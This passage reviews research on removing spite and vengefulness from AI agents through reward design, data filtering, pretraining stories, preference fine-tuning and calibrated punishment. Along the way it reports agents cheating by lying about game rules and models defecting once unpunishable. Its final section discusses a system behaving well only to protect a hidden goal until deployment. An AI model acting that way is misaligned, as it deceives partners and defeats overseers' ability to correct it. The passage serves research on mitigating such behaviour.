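A developer can also reward an agent for its partners' gains. Relative scoring in effect lowers an agent's score by part of each dollar a rival earns, so the reward should add back the same amount to cancel that pressure. That amount is 25 cents when training compares five agents and the full dollar when it compares two.

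The Center would also replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, except where the contest is a safety measure. One example is debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Replacing the games could make models somewhat less capable. Hammond and colleagues note that competing agents keep setting each other harder challenges, which was critical to systems such as AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In *GameSmith*, however, the small model's own games raised its benchmark average by only 2.4 points. *GameSmith*'s developers could also have kept the negotiations and scored each side by the value of what it obtained.

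The Center's list also includes removing games with strategic substitutes, such as the fishing example. Removing these would be a bigger loss, because agents will have to share limited resources in their work. Pairing strangers for single rounds, with their preferences hidden, would keep the games but eliminate the advantage of spite as a commitment.

Whatever the source of a bias, developers can search for inputs that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses. The search has to include competitive prompts. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models became more boastful, inflammatory and aggressive when the prompt stressed competition, but hardly seemed competitive without it. Hammond and colleagues suggest adding scenarios that imply nobody is monitoring the agent. Judging the responses takes the most work, since some refusals and punishments are justified. Training against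 the cases developers find may also leave others uncorrected.

### Changing what the model copies

The easiest remedy for a bias that came from people is to give them clear instructions. The Center proposes telling demonstrators how to behave in tasks with several agents. Raters for the seller's agent could likewise be told that its goal is to earn money and that refusing is better only when it could improve later offers. Even a small effect on raters could matter. By the earlier formula with b = 0.1, lowering the share who prefer retaliation from 55% to 48% cuts the agent's retaliation from 45% to 5%.

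Filtering is also fairly cheap. Xiao and Aranguri spent about $30 on computing to rank the preference pairs, compared with $500 for having a language model judge them. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs did not lower scores in mathematics or instruction-following, but swapping their labels lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to about 68%. Removing all the data from four of the 20 models that had written the replies reduced the unwanted behaviour the most, by 85%, and did not lower the mathematics score either. Checking any of these changes means repeating preference training, which costs far more than the ranking.

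*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that a model trained on records of agents at work can pick up the disposition of the model that generated them, even after the harmful actions have been removed. A developer who finds that a vengeful model wrote the training examples should therefore replace all of them, not just remove the visible acts of revenge.

### Changing the pretraining text

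In the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misaligned choices much more than filtering out discussion of AI did. In many of these stories, an AI system considered a harmful action and decided against it. The filtered text contained little about such situations.

The benefit persisted through later training. All the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 pairs. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

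Adding the stories throughout pretraining lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to 45%. Adding them only at the end, in an extra 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) after the first 550 billion, lowered it to 47%. After later training and without the special prompt, the model trained on the stories only at the end chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained on them throughout. If computing time is proportional to the amount of text, adding the stories at the end takes about 40 hours on an H100 processor if a base model already exists, compared with 20,000 hours for a full run.

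For vengefulness, a developer could add stories in which an agent receives an insulting offer, considers revenge, and takes the money because refusing would achieve nothing. Nobody knows whether this would work as well. Tice and colleagues did not test for spite. They also changed what the text said about AI systems, whereas an agent could learn vengefulness from text about people. Their models were small, with 6.9 billion weights.

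### Training on an explicit preference

Developers can also train an agent to follow a stated preference. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, an older model, on 400 worked examples each. They trained one version to maximise its own points, and the other to give equal weight to the points it expected to earn and the points it would earn if its partner acted as it did. The second preference resembles the one that selection favours, according to Alger's review, when agents tend to meet their own type.

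All the examples came from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move. The researchers then tested the agents on this game and two others, and compared them with people from an earlier experiment:

| | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after partner cooperates | 98% | 0% | 89% | 31% |
| Cooperates after partner defects | 2% | 0% | 6% | 6% |
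| Returns money in a trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% | 33% |
| Accepts a 60:40 split | 100% | 100% | 67% | 96% |
| Accepts an 85:15 split | 54% | 0% | 2% | 81% |

The first two rows show that a few hundred examples can greatly change how an agent plays. Describing the preference in the prompt had not worked. GPT-4o kept cooperating at high rates whether the prompt called it self-interested or moral.

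In the last row, the fine-tuned agents almost never accepted the 85:15 split, although accepting was the better choice under both preferences. A responder got 15 points for accepting and 10 for refusing. In every training example for the self-interested version, the player who moved second defected, because defecting always gave a higher payoff in that game. The model may have learned to be uncooperative when moving second rather than to compare points. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' actions did not always fit their beliefs, and suggest the small, narrow dataset as a possible cause. Training on one game can thus cause the refusals it was meant to prevent in another, so developers need varied examples and separate tests.

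Fine-tuning did not noticeably reduce factual accuracy, and it improved resistance to prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards. When two sellers set prices under instructions that encouraged collusion, the moral version charged customers less than either the self-interested version or the original model did, though still more than the competitive price. But Lu and colleagues did not target spite or test for it. Their ultimatum game, for instance, had no condition in which a lottery produced the unequal split.

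### Whether a less spiteful agent gets worse deals

The main objection to removing spite is that spite can protect an agent. If competitors can see that an agent will no longer accept a loss to hurt them, they may offer it less. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges this risk but expects it to be small, because other agents may not know what determines an agent's preferences, or may have committed to a bargaining policy before they could take those preferences into account. The Center also expects its remedies to matter most when developers have failed to give an AI system the goals they intended, and a worse deal for such a system is not necessarily a loss for people. Overall, the Center considers reducing spite moderately more likely to help than to harm.

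The point about information is weaker when anyone can download a model and test it, and the point about failed alignment doesn't help a company whose well-behaved agent loses money. How much an agent loses depends on how many of its partners know its preferences. Suppose a seller refuses, out of spite, any offer below $33 out of $100. Buyers who know this offer $33, while the others offer $20 and get no deal. Without the spite, informed buyers would offer almost nothing, but the seller would accept $20 from the rest. Removing the spite therefore raises the seller's earnings as long as fewer than about 38% of buyers are informed. If more are informed, the owner can publish a minimum price, which gives the same protection and is easier to change than a preference.

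Generosity without conditions is a greater danger than the absence of spite. Piche and colleagues paired differently trained agents in Trust-and-Split, the game about dividing coins:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points per round | Partner's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Rewarded for both scores | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
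| Reciprocal | Reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |

Agents rewarded for both scores lost badly to greedy partners. The reciprocal agents lost little to greedy partners and still cooperated with their own kind. Their training used a method called Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the usual signal:

signal = own advantage + β × (own recent advantages) × partner's advantage

An advantage is how much better than expected a move turned out, and β sets the strength of the added term. Training strengthens moves that help the partner if the agent has been doing well and weakens them if it has been doing badly. When the researchers trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against a fixed reciprocal agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. When its opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without the reciprocal training, the new agent learned to cheat, for instance by claiming that scissors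 beat rock.

With this method, two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, OLMo 3, broke down. Training also needs both players' results, which competing companies are unlikely to share. Because the added term gives the partner's gains a negative weight after a run of bad results, agents could learn to be vengeful. Developers should therefore check whether these agents still retaliate when retaliating can't change anyone's behaviour.

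The choice of training partners can also reduce exploitation. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), self-interested negotiators that had seldom met partners who walked away tended to exploit agents trained with a fair reward. They got very poor results with partners like themselves. A self-interested agent trained against a self-interested partner scored well, and so did its partners.

### Keeping punishment that deters

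An agent that never punishes would invite defection from some current models. Affonso found that the newest Google models cooperated throughout repeated games but always defected once they could no longer be punished. Hammond and colleagues agree that a willingness to punish is often critical to cooperation, but they call vengefulness a "crude instrument" and prefer carefully calibrated penalties.

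Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, built such calibration into small agents trained from scratch. Each agent first learns which of its partner's moves reduce its own reward most, and treats those as defections. It then scales the fine to the harm. In a public goods game, players who contributed a little received 70% to 79% of the fine for contributing nothing, and full contributors paid nothing. The agent also keeps track of whether its fines reduce defection:

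chance of punishing = 1 − share of past periods in which punishment failed

Against a partner that always defects, this chance falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter. In a game of collecting coins, agents trained this way learned to leave each other's coins alone. Under another method, which rewarded agents for punishing, both agents punished every move and neither learned to collect coins. Rewarding punishment directly gives an agent a reason to harm others whether or not the punishment deters them.

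Tang and colleagues tested only simple games, and their rule meets only part of the standard for deterrence. It accounts for whether past fines worked but not whether anyone can still respond, so an agent could keep punishing in the last round. It also defines defection by the harm to the punisher, so the punisher could fine a partner for competing fairly.

A developer can deal with the last-round problem by including final rounds and single meetings in training and using absolute scoring, so that a punishment that can't deter anyone only lowers the punisher's score. Including occasional accidental defections would also help, because needlessly harsh punishments would then lower the score too. Penalising every refusal or fine would be a mistake, since it would remove deterrence along with vengefulness. The Center suggests examining the reasoning behind an agent's punishments, but a model's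 stated reasons may be as unreliable as people's.

### Whether early training shapes final goals

All these remedies work only if changes in training affect an AI system's eventual goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that they do when a system ends up with goals its developers did not intend, and it considers two possibilities.

The order of training may matter a great deal. A system might first develop a loose collection of motives that earn reward, such as a tendency to hurt rivals in certain games, and these could later settle into a stable goal. Once the system understood its training, it might behave well only to protect that goal until deployment. In that case, developers would need to remove spite early, and to predict which motives their training produces and what goal those motives turn into.

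Alternatively, early experience may hardly matter, and the final goal may depend only on what the training rewards and what neural networks tend to learn. Changing the scoring could still help in that case, but only if the system adopts the goal implied by the scoring, instead of pretending to, and applies it as intended in new situations. The Center is not confident that developers can reduce spite in a misaligned system, but it thinks remedies that take little effort are worth pursuing because current knowledge does not rule out success.

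Tice and colleagues show that pretraining can have effects that last through later training, but their results do not settle which possibility is right. Stories added at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as stories added throughout, so the lasting influence did not have to come early. Their test also measured which action a model chose, and a model hiding a spiteful goal could choose the same actions as one without spite.
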